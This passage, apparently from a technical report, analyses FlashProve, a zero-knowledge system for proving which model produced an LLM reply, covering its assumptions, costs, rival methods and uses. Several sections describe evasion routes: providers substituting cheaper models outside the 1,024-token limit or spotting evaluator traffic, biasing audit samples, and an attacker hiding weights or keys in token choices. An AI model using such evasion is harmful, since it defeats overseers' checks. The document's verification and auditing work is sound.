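A theorem that is true but too weak is a greater danger for FlashProve than a false one, which has no proof. If the soundness theorem established only that matching weights exist, and not that the prover holds them, it would rule out almost nothing. Song discarded an early design partly because its digests had so many possible inputs that a consistent record of the computation always existed. Cryptographers avoid this weakness by requiring a procedure that can extract the weights from any successful prover.

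A theorem can also depend on a condition that the client can't check. For example, Sable's theorem depends on the range of the weights, which the client can't verify when the model is closed.

Gaps between a paper and its Lean code are common enough to be worth looking for. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena estimates that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did). Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, but FlashProve fits their argument well.

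Since Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, someone has to compare them. 杨 gives the length of the protocol paper as 114 pages, so this is a substantial job, even with the visualizer. A reviewer could begin with these questions:

- Does the relation in Lean include the correct choice of experts and a rule for ties?
- Does the soundness theorem cover the parameters that the code uses, such as the number of random queries?
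- Does it assume anything about the weights that only the provider can check?
- Does zero knowledge hold for all 688,127 batches together, or only for a single proof?
- Can one client's proof reveal anything about other clients' requests in the same batch? In Sable it can.
- Does the code contain unusual axioms, or the word "sorry", which Lean uses to mark a missing proof?

Such a review can require reading only a small part of the code. One of Xena's examples is an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Pogorelec and 杨 give no such figure for FlashProve.

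Someone also has to compile the Lean code, because Lean checks the proofs only during compilation. Xena's author could not compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on their own computer and had to use a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. FlashProve's Lean code may also need a large machine.

### Whom the client still has to trust

| Party | Does the client have to trust it? | What failure would look like |
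|---|---|---|
| Provider | Not for the proved statement, but for everything outside it | Under the default check, another model writes most of the reply and the proof still passes |
| Router between client and provider | No, if the client gets the commitment elsewhere and compares the text | The proof is missing or doesn't match the reply |
| Maker of the provider's chips | No | A faulty chip produces proofs that the verifier rejects |
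| Publisher of the commitment | Yes, unless clients can compare commitments or recompute them | Different clients hold different commitments, and all their proofs pass |
| Whoever links the commitment to a named or evaluated model | Yes | Every proof passes, but for a different model from the one advertised or tested |
| Authors of the verifier | Yes, though the Lean proofs reduce what a reviewer has to read | Honest proofs pass as usual, and so does a forgery |
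| Lean's kernel | Yes, if the client relies on the Lean proofs | Lean accepts a false theorem, which hides a flaw in the protocol |
| The client's own machine | Yes | Malware reports "accepted" for any proof |

The kernel is a small but real risk. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, which a public postmortem described in August 2026. Such a bug can let Lean accept a false theorem. Checking the proofs with a second, independently written kernel makes such an error much less likely to go unnoticed.

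If a commitment is linked to the wrong model, the verifier's cryptography cannot correct the error. For an open model, the provider can publish the randomness behind its commitment, which reveals nothing secret because the weights are already public. Anyone with a suitable GPU can then recompute the commitment in about 39 minutes.

For a closed model, an auditor could do the same under a confidentiality agreement and sign the result. The client then has to trust the auditor instead of the provider.

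An evaluator without the weights can ask for proofs during the evaluation. Suppose the provider serves the integer model, and the evaluator asks for 100 default checks at random positions after the provider has fixed its replies. A different model that disagrees with the committed one at 30% of positions would pass them all with probability 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The evaluator can then publish its results alongside the commitment, and customers can check proofs against that commitment instead of relying on the model's name.

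### The cryptographic assumptions

FlashProve needs its hash function, BLAKE2b, to resist collisions. If a provider could find two inputs with the same hash, it could change a committed value after seeing the verifier's challenge. With 256-bit hashes, the best general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any existing computer. No practical attack on the full BLAKE2b is publicly known.

The other assumption concerns the Fiat-Shamir transformation, in which the prover computes its own challenges with a hash function. Security proofs usually treat this function as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns a fresh random answer to every new input. A real hash function is a short public program, so such a security proof shows only that an attack would have to exploit the inner workings of the hash.

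In this model, a cheat who can compute *Q* hashes has at most about a *Q* × ε chance of succeeding, where ε is the largest chance that any single challenge lets a false proof pass. Solberg gives the security level in bits as log₂(1/ε), which is 103.4 for Sable. A cheat who computes 2⁶⁴ hashes would then succeed with probability at most about 2⁻³⁹·⁴, or one in 700 billion. At 128 bits, the target that 孙 reports for FlashProve's tests, the limit would be about 2⁻⁶⁴. Without the prover's computational puzzle, Sable's random queries would provide only 73.4 bits.

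The security level also depends on how the security proof combines the errors of different steps. 杨 reports that FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks per inference. If the security proof added equal errors from all of them, the security level would fall by about 11 bits. Solberg avoids such a loss for Sable, whose proofs draw about half a million challenges, by bounding the error of each challenge separately.

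A proof system that is secure in the random-oracle model can be insecure with a real hash function. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a proof system built from many sumchecks. For any hash function the designer might choose, they could construct a computation that evaluates that function and for which a prover could prove a false result. This attack doesn't carry over directly to FlashProve, because the integer model fixes the computation and the provider can choose only the weights. The provider would have to find weights that make a language model compute BLAKE2b.

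The proximity tests rely on theorems about Reed-Solomon codes, and the choice of theorem determines how many queries a system needs. The following figures are for a list twice as long as the polynomial, as in Sable, and for the 73.4 bits that Sable's queries provide.

| Basis for the calculation | Share of wrong values that the test must catch | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Proven, simplest case | 25% | 177 |
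| Proven, near the Johnson bound (Sable) | 28% | 153 |
| Conjectured, near the theoretical limit | 50% | 74 |

The conjecture in the last row would allow fewer queries and therefore smaller proofs. But Crites and Stewart disproved its strongest versions in *On Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (2025), so a system that relied on those versions needs more queries or a weaker conjecture. Sable relies on proven bounds, but Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers its exact combination of techniques and so assembled the argument from several results.

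Solberg doesn't say which bound FlashProve uses. The Lean code should show this, because a theorem that depends on an unproved conjecture has to include it as an axiom or a condition.

Razzaq reports the claim that FlashProve is secure against quantum computers. 杨 explains that this claim rests on its use of the hash function BLAKE2 instead of elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with Shor's algorithm, but no comparable attack on good hash functions is known. In *Succinct Arguments in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2019), Manohar, Spooner and Chiesa, who is one of FlashProve's authors, proved that this general way of building proofs can remain secure against an attacker with a quantum computer.

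This supports the choice of design, but a quantum computer could still weaken 128 bits of ordinary security. Grover's algorithm searches *N* possibilities in roughly √*N* steps, so a search of 2¹²⁸ attempts would take about 2⁶⁴ quantum steps. These steps would have to run largely one after another, which makes the attack much harder than one whose 2⁶⁴ steps could run in parallel.

### Other methods and whom they require the client to trust

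Other ways of checking a reply take far less computation than a FlashProve proof, but the client has to trust someone else.

| Method | Whom the client trusts | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Publisher of the commitment, authors of the verifier | Commitment, full text of the window, proof |
| Hardware attestation | Chip maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, reviewers of the attested program | Signed report, hash of the approved program |
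| Signed receipt | The signer | Signer's public key |
| Re-execution | Whoever reruns the model | Weights, full text and, for sampled replies, often the random seed |

With hardware attestation, the processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the chip maker can vouch for. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved program. Attestation can cover the floating-point model as served, including every token and the random sampling, so it can establish more about a reply than FlashProve's default check.

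Besides the chip maker's keys and firmware, the client has to trust the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as timing or power use. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the H100's declared protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a weakness when the client suspects the provider, which often has the machine in its own building. Song adds that the method works only on certain GPUs, and not on other AI chips such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

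A signed receipt solves one of the problems in Anthropic's announcement, though it can't show whether the provider is telling the truth. If the company that made the model signs each reply, a routing service can't pass off another model's text as that company's, because it can't forge the signature. A client who trusts the company and distrusts only the router therefore has little need for a zkSNARK. The receipt also gives the client evidence of what the company claimed, which could be useful in a later dispute. Companies that host open models often didn't make them, so the client must still trust the host that signs the reply.

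Re-execution works when someone other than the provider has the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider record short fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. The fingerprints use locality-sensitive hashing, which, unlike a cryptographic hash, gives similar results for similar inputs, so small floating-point differences need not cause a mismatch. According to the paper's summary, other providers can later use the fingerprints to detect a changed model or prompt, with a fraction of the original computation.

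Song discusses TOPLOC, DiFR and other methods that compare a reply with a second run, and considers them effective when the checker has the weights, the complete text and the sampling seed. A client of a closed model cannot see the weights or any hidden prompt, so it would have to rely on an auditor, who would also see the client's conversation. The auditor also needs evidence that its copy of the weights is the one in service, though a mismatch in the results would reveal most differences.

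The client can avoid relying on a single auditor by having several parties run the same request. In refereed delegation, if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and recomputes only that step. This works as long as at least one party is honest, has the weights and runs the model with exactly repeatable results. Song argues that this doesn't suit a single company with a closed model, because no independent party can run it.

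## What proving costs in time, money and data

Anthropic benchmarked the prover on one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores, using the 4-bit weights of Llama 4 Maverick and windows of 1,024 tokens. Razzaq reports the speeds from the repository's performance guide.

| Requests per batch | Tokens per second | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111.23 | 9.2 seconds |
| 64 | 123.31 | 8.3 seconds |

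According to the guide, batches of 64 are unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, so the figures below are for batches of 24, which took 221 to 226 seconds.

The speeds include all the text in the windows, even text that the proof takes as given. Under the default check, a batch of 24 processes 24,576 tokens but verifies only 24 of them, a rate of about one verified token every nine seconds.

### Waiting for a proof

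If a provider proves one request alone, the client can finish checking the proof about 83 seconds after the prover starts. Proving takes 59 seconds, downloading the 18.78 MB proof takes three seconds at 50 megabits per second, and checking it takes 21 seconds on one CPU thread. In a batch of 24 requests, the same steps take about four minutes. If the GPU is always busy, a request also waits an average of 110 seconds for the current batch to finish.

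Using 24 threads instead of one shortens the check only from 21 seconds to 17, so most of the verifier's work must run one step after another. A client with many proofs is therefore better off giving each one its own thread. If memory allows, 24 cores could check 24 proofs in little more than 21 seconds, whereas using all 24 threads on one proof at a time would take nearly seven minutes. One GPU in continuous use produces a proof every 9.2 seconds, enough to keep two to three CPU cores busy checking.

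The proof for a full window is also some 4,600 times as big as the text, which takes up about 4 KB. A client that checks 1,000 replies a month would download 18.8 GB of proofs, plus the 6.5 MB commitment.

### The price of a reply

H100 rental prices differ between cloud companies, but each dollar of the hourly price adds about 0.26 cents to the cost of a request in a full batch. For reference, Solberg uses the cloud company CoreWeave's public price of $2.50 an hour for a different GPU, the RTX PRO 6000. At that rate, a FlashProve proof would cost 0.64 cents in a full batch or 4.1 cents alone. Proving a million tokens takes 2.5 GPU-hours, which would cost about $6.20 at the same rate.

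A provider that proved a million full-window requests a day would need about 107 GPUs, which would cost $6,400 a day at this price. It would also have to send 18.8 TB of proofs a day, and its clients would need about 240 CPU cores running continuously to check them all.

The cost of checking a 200-token reply depends on the policy. The table assumes full batches and uses the cost of a full window. A shorter window should take less work, so the figures are probably somewhat too high for a 300-token prompt with a 200-token reply.

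| Policy | Reply tokens checked | GPU time | Price at $2.50 an hour | Data | Check on one thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default check | 1 | 9.2 seconds | 0.64 cents | 19 MB | 21 seconds |
| Ten default checks | 10 | 92 seconds | 6.4 cents | 188 MB | 3.5 minutes |
| A default check for every token | 200 | 31 minutes | $1.28 | 3.8 GB | 70 minutes |
| One whole-reply check | 200, by a looser criterion | About 9.2 seconds | About 0.64 cents | About 19 MB | About 21 seconds |

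The last row relies on the test 孙 reported, in which checking every token made no measurable difference to the proving time. It also rests on the assumption that the proof's size and the time to check it stay about the same.

The 200 default checks take a long time because each one proves nearly the same computation again. Sable avoids this repetition by proving the exact choice of every generated token in a single pass. Checking random sampling adds no measurable time. In Solberg's test with 16 generated tokens, the proof took 92.3 seconds with sampling and 92.5 seconds with greedy decoding.

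### The baseline behind the overhead

Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 across runs and about 94 at the heaviest load tested. The baseline is vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, running Maverick in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, on eight H100s. The comparison is per GPU, so it counts the time of all eight. An overhead of 72 implies that the eight GPUs would process a batch of 24,576 tokens in about 0.4 seconds with vLLM.

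The ratio rises with load because vLLM becomes more efficient, not because the prover slows down. Under a heavier load, vLLM can use the weights for more requests each time it reads them from memory. The increase from 72 to 94 means that vLLM processed about 31% more tokens per GPU-second.

A better-optimized baseline would raise the ratio further. If both sides count the same tokens, the baseline runs at 72 times the prover's speed, or about 8,000 tokens per second per GPU. With 16.15 billion active parameters and two operations per parameter, that is about 260 trillion operations per second, or 13% of the H100's theoretical FP8 peak. A server that reached 40% of the peak would raise the overhead to about 220. Mixture-of-experts models rarely reach 40%, because tokens have to travel between the GPUs that hold different experts, but the overhead could still exceed 94.

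The mix of input and output tokens matters even more, because generating a token takes far more GPU time than reading one. The compute needed for proving hardly depends on the mix. Pogorelec doesn't say how much of the vLLM work was generation.

Solberg's measurements of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, show how much this can change the ratio. The table compares Sable's proving time with normal inference on the same GPU. SGLang is another open-source serving program. The last two rows are based on the assumption that proving time grows in proportion to the length of the text, reaching about 104 seconds for 4,608 tokens.

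| Normal inference | GPU time per request | Sable's overhead |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang in FP8, reading 4,096 tokens | 0.46 seconds | 201 |
| The same, plus 15 more generated tokens | About 1.1 seconds | About 90 |
| Solberg's own integer engine, reading the prompt and generating 16 tokens | 1.86 seconds | 50 |
| SGLang in FP8, 4,096 tokens of prompt and 512 of reply, one request at a time | 20.7 seconds | 5 |
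| The same, 32 requests at a time | 1.4 seconds | 74 |

The proof takes a lot of GPU time. The overhead is only 5 because the baseline serves one request at a time, which uses the GPU very inefficiently. A provider can estimate its own overhead by dividing FlashProve's 9.2 GPU-seconds per request by the GPU time its servers need for a typical request.

The overhead counts only GPU time. It excludes the prover's 24 CPU cores and hundreds of gigabytes of main memory, the bandwidth for the proofs, and the client's work. Setup adds a little time, at 39 minutes per commitment.

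Serving the integer model may cost more too. In Solberg's tests with 32 requests at a time, the integer engine produced 213 tokens per second, while SGLang produced 366 in FP8. A provider that switched from SGLang to the integer engine would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs, even before generating any proofs. Most of the difference came from reading prompts, where the integer engine was 2.7 times slower. Solberg attributes part of the gap to less polished software, so it could shrink.

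### Earlier zero-knowledge systems

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) put zero-knowledge verification at thousands of times the cost of ordinary inference, citing zkLLM. A rough calculation supports the figure. According to Solberg, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's processing of 2,048 tokens on an A100, an older GPU. Processing those tokens without a proof takes about 53 trillion operations, or a third of a second at half the A100's peak speed, so proving took roughly 2,400 times as long.

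Constantin, citing Anthropic's post, reports that the only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, but doesn't name the system or its hardware. FlashProve needs nine seconds of GPU time for 1,000 tokens in a full batch, which is about 5,700 times faster. If the earlier system proved a single request, the fairer comparison is with FlashProve's single-request speed of 57 seconds per 1,000 tokens, which is about 900 times faster. Newer hardware could still account for some of that speedup.

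*DeepProve*, an open-source system, also proves complete inference, from the input text to the most likely next token. Its documentation lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models. DeepProve can spread one proof over several machines to reach up to 1,855 tokens per minute, or 31 per second. Its proofs take one to four seconds to check, much less time than FlashProve's. But a speed in tokens per second is hard to interpret without knowing the model's size. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, less than 1% of Maverick's active parameters.

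A modified version of DeepProve has handled a much larger model, Llama-2-70B, by proving only randomly sampled layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this method to models from GPT-2 up to that size. The Llama-2-70B result comes from a single run, and most of the paper's other timings are also single observations.

### Sable

Sable is the closest system to FlashProve in speed. It runs on one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory that is about equal to an H100 for this work under Solberg's cost model. The overhead in the table is relative to Solberg's own integer engine.

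| Model and text | Proving time | Overhead | Proof size | Check on one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 50 | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B, four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 seconds | 45 | 239 MiB | 27 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | 41 | 346 MiB | 40 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B, 16,384 tokens | 669 seconds | 50 | 477 MiB | 56 seconds |
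| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | 84.7 seconds | 17 | 106 MiB | 20 seconds |

Four short texts take much less time than one long text with the same number of tokens. In attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so a text of 16,384 tokens requires about four times as many comparisons as four texts of 4,096. FlashProve's benchmark avoids most of this extra time because its windows are short. Sable's GPU runs out of memory at 32,768 tokens.

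The low overhead in the last row comes mainly from a slow baseline. Solberg's engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. That is about five times as long as it takes with the dense Qwen3-32B. Compared only with reading the prompt, the overhead is 41.

To compare systems across models, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. The results are in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second:

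| System | Picoseconds per active parameter and token | Longest text | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| FlashProve, Maverick | 0.56 | 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 | 16,384 tokens | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.4 to 6.3 | 16,384 tokens | No |

FlashProve does well on this measure, given that it also has to do the extra work for zero knowledge, but the measure favors it. Some of the work, such as attention and handling the weights of unused experts, doesn't shrink with the number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, so this fixed work is spread over fewer of them.

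noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports another recent figure. The developers of a system called Attestable claim 53 tokens per second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, with a single text of 16,000 tokens. If all 31 billion parameters are active, that is about 0.6 picoseconds by Solberg's measure, close to FlashProve but with far longer text. The benchmarks carry the label "alpha", and as of 12 August no outsider could rerun them or examine the proof system. noze warns against reading progress into ratios between figures from such different conditions.

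Sable's proofs are 6 to 27 times as large as FlashProve's, but they also cover more text. FlashProve's proof takes about 18 KB per token. Sable's takes 35 KB per token for one text of 4,096 tokens, 22 KB for one of 16,384, and 15 KB when four texts share a proof. Checking a long conversation therefore takes a similar amount of data per token with either system.

Solberg wants to make Sable's proofs much smaller through recursion. A second proof would show that the verifier accepts the first, and the client would receive only the second. Much of the second proof would concern hashing, and Solberg estimates from measurements that proving this part would take about 5.5 seconds for a 4,096-token text, or 6% of the main proving time. The other parts, including the layers that would add zero knowledge, don't exist yet.

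A more accurate integer model would also take longer to prove. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for some of the values in attention would raise the share of positions where Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original from 86.3% to 88.6%. The change would lengthen proving by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384, according to Solberg's cost model.

### Proving only a sample

A provider can use less GPU time by proving only a random sample of its requests. If it proves 1% of them and its requests resemble those in the benchmark, proving takes 0.72 to 0.94 times as much GPU time as serving all of them. A provider with 100 GPUs for serving would need another 72 to 94 for proofs, instead of the 7,200 to 9,400 needed to prove every request.

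The chance of catching a cheat depends on the number of checks and not on the share of requests that they cover. Suppose a provider substitutes another model for a fraction *s* of its replies, and a check on a substituted reply fails with probability *d*. Then *n* random checks all miss the substitution with probability

(1 − *sd*)^*n*.

If 1% of replies are substituted and a check always detects a substituted reply, the chance that 300 checks all miss the substitution is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With default checks and two models that disagree at 30% of positions, that chance rises to 41%.

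| Share of replies substituted | Checks for a 95% chance, if every check detects it | GPU time | Checks for a 95% chance, if 30% of checks detect it | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 minutes | 99 | 15 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes | 998 | 2.6 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours | 9,985 | 26 hours |

For a provider with a million requests a day, 300 checks cover 0.03% of a day's requests and add about 2% to 3% to the GPU time. Proving 1% would take 10,000 checks, many more than are needed to catch a substitution rate of 1%. A provider with 1,000 requests a day that proves 1% of them would run only ten checks a day, so it would need a month to collect 300.

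This calculation assumes that the provider serves the integer model. With the 16-bit model, about 20 of 300 default checks would fail even if the provider didn't cheat. Substituting 1% of the replies would add less than one failure on average, which is far too few to notice.

The provider also has to fix its replies before anyone draws the sample. If it knows in advance which requests the auditor will pick, it can use the committed model for those and a cheaper one for the rest, and every check passes. A client that already has the reply can simply choose at random whether to ask for a proof. An outside auditor needs another method:

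1. At the end of the day, the provider publishes a Merkle root over all requests and replies.
2. Clients confirm that the log behind the root contains the replies they received.
3. A random number that the provider can't predict or influence then selects the sample.
4. The provider proves the selected replies, and the auditor counts a missing proof as a failure.

Storing the text for this takes only about 4 GB per million full windows.

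The random number must not come from a hash of the provider's own root, or the provider could keep changing the root until the sample missed the cheating. If 300 checks have a 5% chance of missing it, the provider would need only about 20 attempts. A zkSNARK can safely use hashes for its challenges because each attempt to cheat has a tiny chance of success, but in an audit that chance is large by design. *Seal, Then Sample* includes an experiment on such repeated attempts, with 200 trials per setting and control runs that use public randomness.

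Other audit methods can check more replies for the same money. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also checks a small fraction of requests and reports that its audits reduce a server's throughput by less than 1%. A provider using FlashProve could prove at most one request in 7,200, or one in 9,400 at the heaviest load, to keep the extra GPU time below 1%.

Random audits offer little protection for a single important reply. If the provider proves 1% of requests and an attacker alters just one reply, the audit has a 99% chance of missing it. A client that depends on that reply should request a whole-reply check, which costs well under a cent in a full batch at the yardstick price.

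## Deciding where FlashProve can be used

A FlashProve proof costs well under a cent in a full batch, so price rules out fewer uses than the conditions a service must meet before it can produce a proof do. Most commercial services don't meet those conditions today.

### What a deployment has to accept

The prompt and the reply together must fit into 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words of English. A provider can't prove only the last 1,024 tokens of a longer conversation, because the model's scores also depended on the earlier text. A system prompt counts toward the limit, and the client can read it because the whole window is public. The limit also excludes most models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

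An exact check requires the provider to serve the integer model with greedy decoding. Everyone who sends the same prompt then gets the same reply, which suits data extraction better than creative writing. A provider that keeps its floating-point model or samples its replies has to rely on the looser whole-reply check. In either case, the proof arrives after the reply, so the client must either wait minutes for it or act on unchecked text.

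Some tasks meet these conditions easily. If the model answers with a single token, such as "yes", a category or the letter of a multiple-choice option, the default check covers the entire answer. A developer could prove its model's score on a public test of 1,000 short multiple-choice questions with about 2.6 GPU-hours and 19 GB of proofs. The score would be the integer model's, and anyone could confirm that the developer had included every question.

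### Adapting the code to another model

The published benchmarks are for Llama 4 Maverick. Neither Pogorelec nor Solberg describes how to adapt FlashProve to other models, but most of the required work can be inferred from the design.

A fine-tuned version of Maverick is the easiest case. The architecture stays the same, so the provider only has to convert the new weights to integers, test the result and publish a new commitment.

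A different architecture needs a new integer model, with its own scales, rounding rules and lookup tables, and someone has to show that no intermediate value can wrap around the prime. Accuracy depends on details that differ between models. Some models have a few activations far larger than the rest, which leaves little precision for the others. Sable reduces this problem with a random rotation that spreads out the large values. Solberg also found a better way to divide the scaling between two inputs of the attention step in the Qwen3 models. This change adds no work to the proof, and it removed 53% of the loss in text prediction (measured by perplexity) for one Qwen3 model but only 23% for another.

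The prover and the verifier also need equations for every operation that a model has and Maverick doesn't. To extend Sable from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Solberg had to add an extra normalization step in attention and, for one model, the selection of experts. Maverick's router picks one of 128 experts, so its proof only has to identify the highest score. Many other models combine several experts for each token, so their proofs have to show that the model selected the right experts and mixed their results in the correct proportions.

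How much of the Lean work can be reused for a new model depends on how general the theorems are. If they hold for any computation written in a certain form, the new model only needs a description in that form. If they refer to Maverick's layers, someone has to extend the proofs. A team can find out which is the case by reading the Lean statements in the repository before adapting the code.

Hardware needs are easier to estimate. At the same 4-bit precision, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 580 GB of main memory for the weights alone. If it used 32 billion parameters per token, about twice as many as Maverick uses, proving would take roughly twice as long.

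### Customers of routing services

When a customer uses a routing service, the company that hosts the model makes the proof, the router passes it on, and the customer checks it. An accepted proof shows that the host's committed weights are consistent with the reply, as far as the chosen check can establish. The customer can also tell from the proof whether the router changed the prompt, because the window won't match the customer's text if it did.

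Constantin mentions that a possible substitute is a distilled model, which developers train to imitate a larger model's output. Distilled models are harder for the default check to catch than unrelated models. Suppose a router sends every request to a substitute, whose host then obtains proofs from the real model's host. If the substitute disagrees with the committed model at 30% of positions, nine checks at random positions give a 95% chance of catching it. If it is a good imitation that disagrees at only 10%, the customer needs 29 checks for the same chance. Both figures hold only if the real host serves the integer model, since rounding would otherwise cause almost as many failures as the imitation does.

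The customer also has to decide which commitments to accept. Several hosts may offer the same open model at different precisions, and each version has its own commitment. If a router's operator promises only "Llama 4 Maverick", the router can send a request to any of these hosts without breaking that promise.

For a closed model, a signature from the company that made it already exposes a dishonest router. FlashProve is more useful for open models, where the customer may distrust the host too. But anyone with suitable hardware can rerun an open model, so a customer with many requests can ask a third party to recheck some of them. The fingerprints that Ong and colleagues propose would make rechecking cheaper. FlashProve is preferable when the customer doesn't want to rely on a third party, and when the requests are short.

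### Outside evaluators

An evaluator wants to know whether customers get the same model it tested. The developer makes the proofs. The evaluator checks them against a single commitment during the evaluation, and again later through an ordinary customer account, to confirm that the weights are the same.

Nobody can ask for a proof of a request over the 1,024-token limit, so a provider can send all longer requests to a cheaper model undetected by FlashProve. This leaves long tasks with tools unchecked, and safety evaluations often involve such tasks. Even within the limit, the evaluator's later requests have to resemble normal traffic. If they all consist of the same short test questions, the provider can recognize them and use the evaluated model only for those.

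The product may behave differently from the model the evaluator tested, even if the weights are identical. A new system prompt, different tools or a weaker output filter can make test results obsolete without changing the commitment, so the evaluator has to record these settings and check them separately.

For now, the proofs are best suited to a narrow supplement to an evaluation, in which the evaluator sends a few hundred short requests at random times from accounts that the provider can't link to the evaluator. To show an auditor that inference took place in a controlled environment, noze points to hardware attestation, which is available now. Attestation works with long texts and the floating-point model, but the evaluator has to trust the chip maker.

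### Tampered inference servers

A laboratory may worry that an attacker has taken over one of its inference servers. 孙 gives Anthropic's example of an attacker who mixes malicious content into normal answers. In this case, the laboratory is both prover and verifier. It sends stored replies to separate machines that make the proofs, and another machine checks those proofs.

This requires the whole-reply check, since the default check takes almost all of the text as given. The proofs also have to come from machines the attacker doesn't control, and the stored text has to match what the client received.

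But the laboratory already has the weights, so it can rerun the stored replies on the separate machines and compare the results. Rerunning takes about as much GPU time as normal inference, or less, because the machines can process a finished reply in one pass. A proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as normal inference. Deterministic serving software makes the comparison exact. The company Thinking Machines, which uses such software in training runs, reports a slowdown of about 5%. With a proof, though, the checking machine needs no copy of the weights, so it isn't a target for theft. This advantage matters more when customers or an outside security company do the checking.

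An attacker might also try to smuggle out the weights by encoding them in ordinary replies. Under the strict check, the attacker can't choose the tokens, so they can't hide anything in them. If a looser check accepted either of two tokens at 10% of positions, a 200-token reply could carry 20 bits. Sending out Maverick's 232 GB of weights would then take about 93 billion replies, but a small secret such as a 256-bit key would take only 13.

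Both methods detect tampering late. 孙 notes that a user may receive a malicious answer before anyone notices, and that information already leaked through a reply can't be taken back. They can still limit how long an attacker stays undetected, but they don't replace securing the server.

### Tracing where a text came from

Razzaq lists text provenance among Anthropic's proposed uses. Suppose a developer says that a frontier model reviewed a piece of software. A chat log is easy to fake, but the developer can ask the provider for a proof and publish it with the log. Readers can then check the proof against the provider's commitment.

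A FlashProve proof shows that the model produced the text in response to a particular prompt, but not that the model composed it. Anyone can ask a model to repeat a text word for word and get a valid proof for the result. Readers therefore need to see the prompt to judge whether the model composed the text, so a person who wants to keep the prompt private can't use FlashProve to show this. A missing proof is no evidence that a human wrote the text.

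Anthropic has announced a watermark and signed metadata for Claude models launched from August 2026. The provider adds these marks without needing anyone's cooperation on individual requests, so they can help readers even when the person who publishes the text would rather hide its origin. FlashProve only helps when somebody asks for a proof, stores it and passes it on.

Editing weakens a watermark, as a common design shows, though Anthropic's may work differently. At each position, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the provider makes tokens from one half somewhat more likely. An ordinary text of 200 tokens has about 100 from the favored halves. If the watermark raises the share to 70%, the text has about 140, which is 5.7 standard deviations above that average. If an editor replaces half of the tokens, the expected number drops to 120. About one ordinary text in 350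 reaches that number by chance, which is too many for a reliable accusation. In many designs, the division also depends on the preceding tokens, so each edit weakens the watermark more than this calculation suggests.

Signed metadata is exact as long as it stays attached, but copying the text into a new document usually leaves the metadata behind. Changing the signed text also invalidates the signature. Even with a valid signature, readers rely on the signer's word about which model wrote the text.

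A FlashProve proof is just as sensitive to editing, since it covers one exact sequence of tokens. The publisher can still keep the original reply and its proof next to the edited version so readers can see what changed. Combining a proof with a watermark is difficult because most watermarks influence which token the provider chooses. A watermarked reply will usually contain tokens that weren't the model's first choice, which fail a strict greedy check. To prove such a reply exactly, the provider would have to include the watermark's rule in the relation.

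### Proving that a search found nothing

Anthropic also suggests using FlashProve to prove that a model attempted a task and failed. In an example 孙 reports, a provider proves before a software release that a model used at least a million tokens examining a patch without finding a vulnerability.

In the test of the whole-reply check, 孙 reports 39.1 checked reply tokens per second. At that rate, a million tokens would take 7.1 GPU-hours, a manageable cost of about $18 at $2.50 an hour. They would need around 2,700 proofs totaling 52 GB, and checking the proofs would take 16 hours on one CPU core.

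The result would be harder to interpret. The provider chooses the prompts, and a model given poor instructions will find little in a million tokens. The provider can also run two million tokens and submit only the half without findings. To prevent this, the provider would have to commit to all the prompts in advance, ideally prompts written by the checker, and then account for each one. With greedy decoding, a prompt always gives the same reply, so committing to the prompts also fixes the replies and leaves the provider nothing to select.

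The 1,024-token window is also too small for a model to examine a large patch or the code around it, and many vulnerabilities come from the interaction of distant parts of a program. The prompts are public, so whoever checks the proofs can read the code. For now, this use is practical only for small, self-contained pieces of code.

### Regulators and approved models

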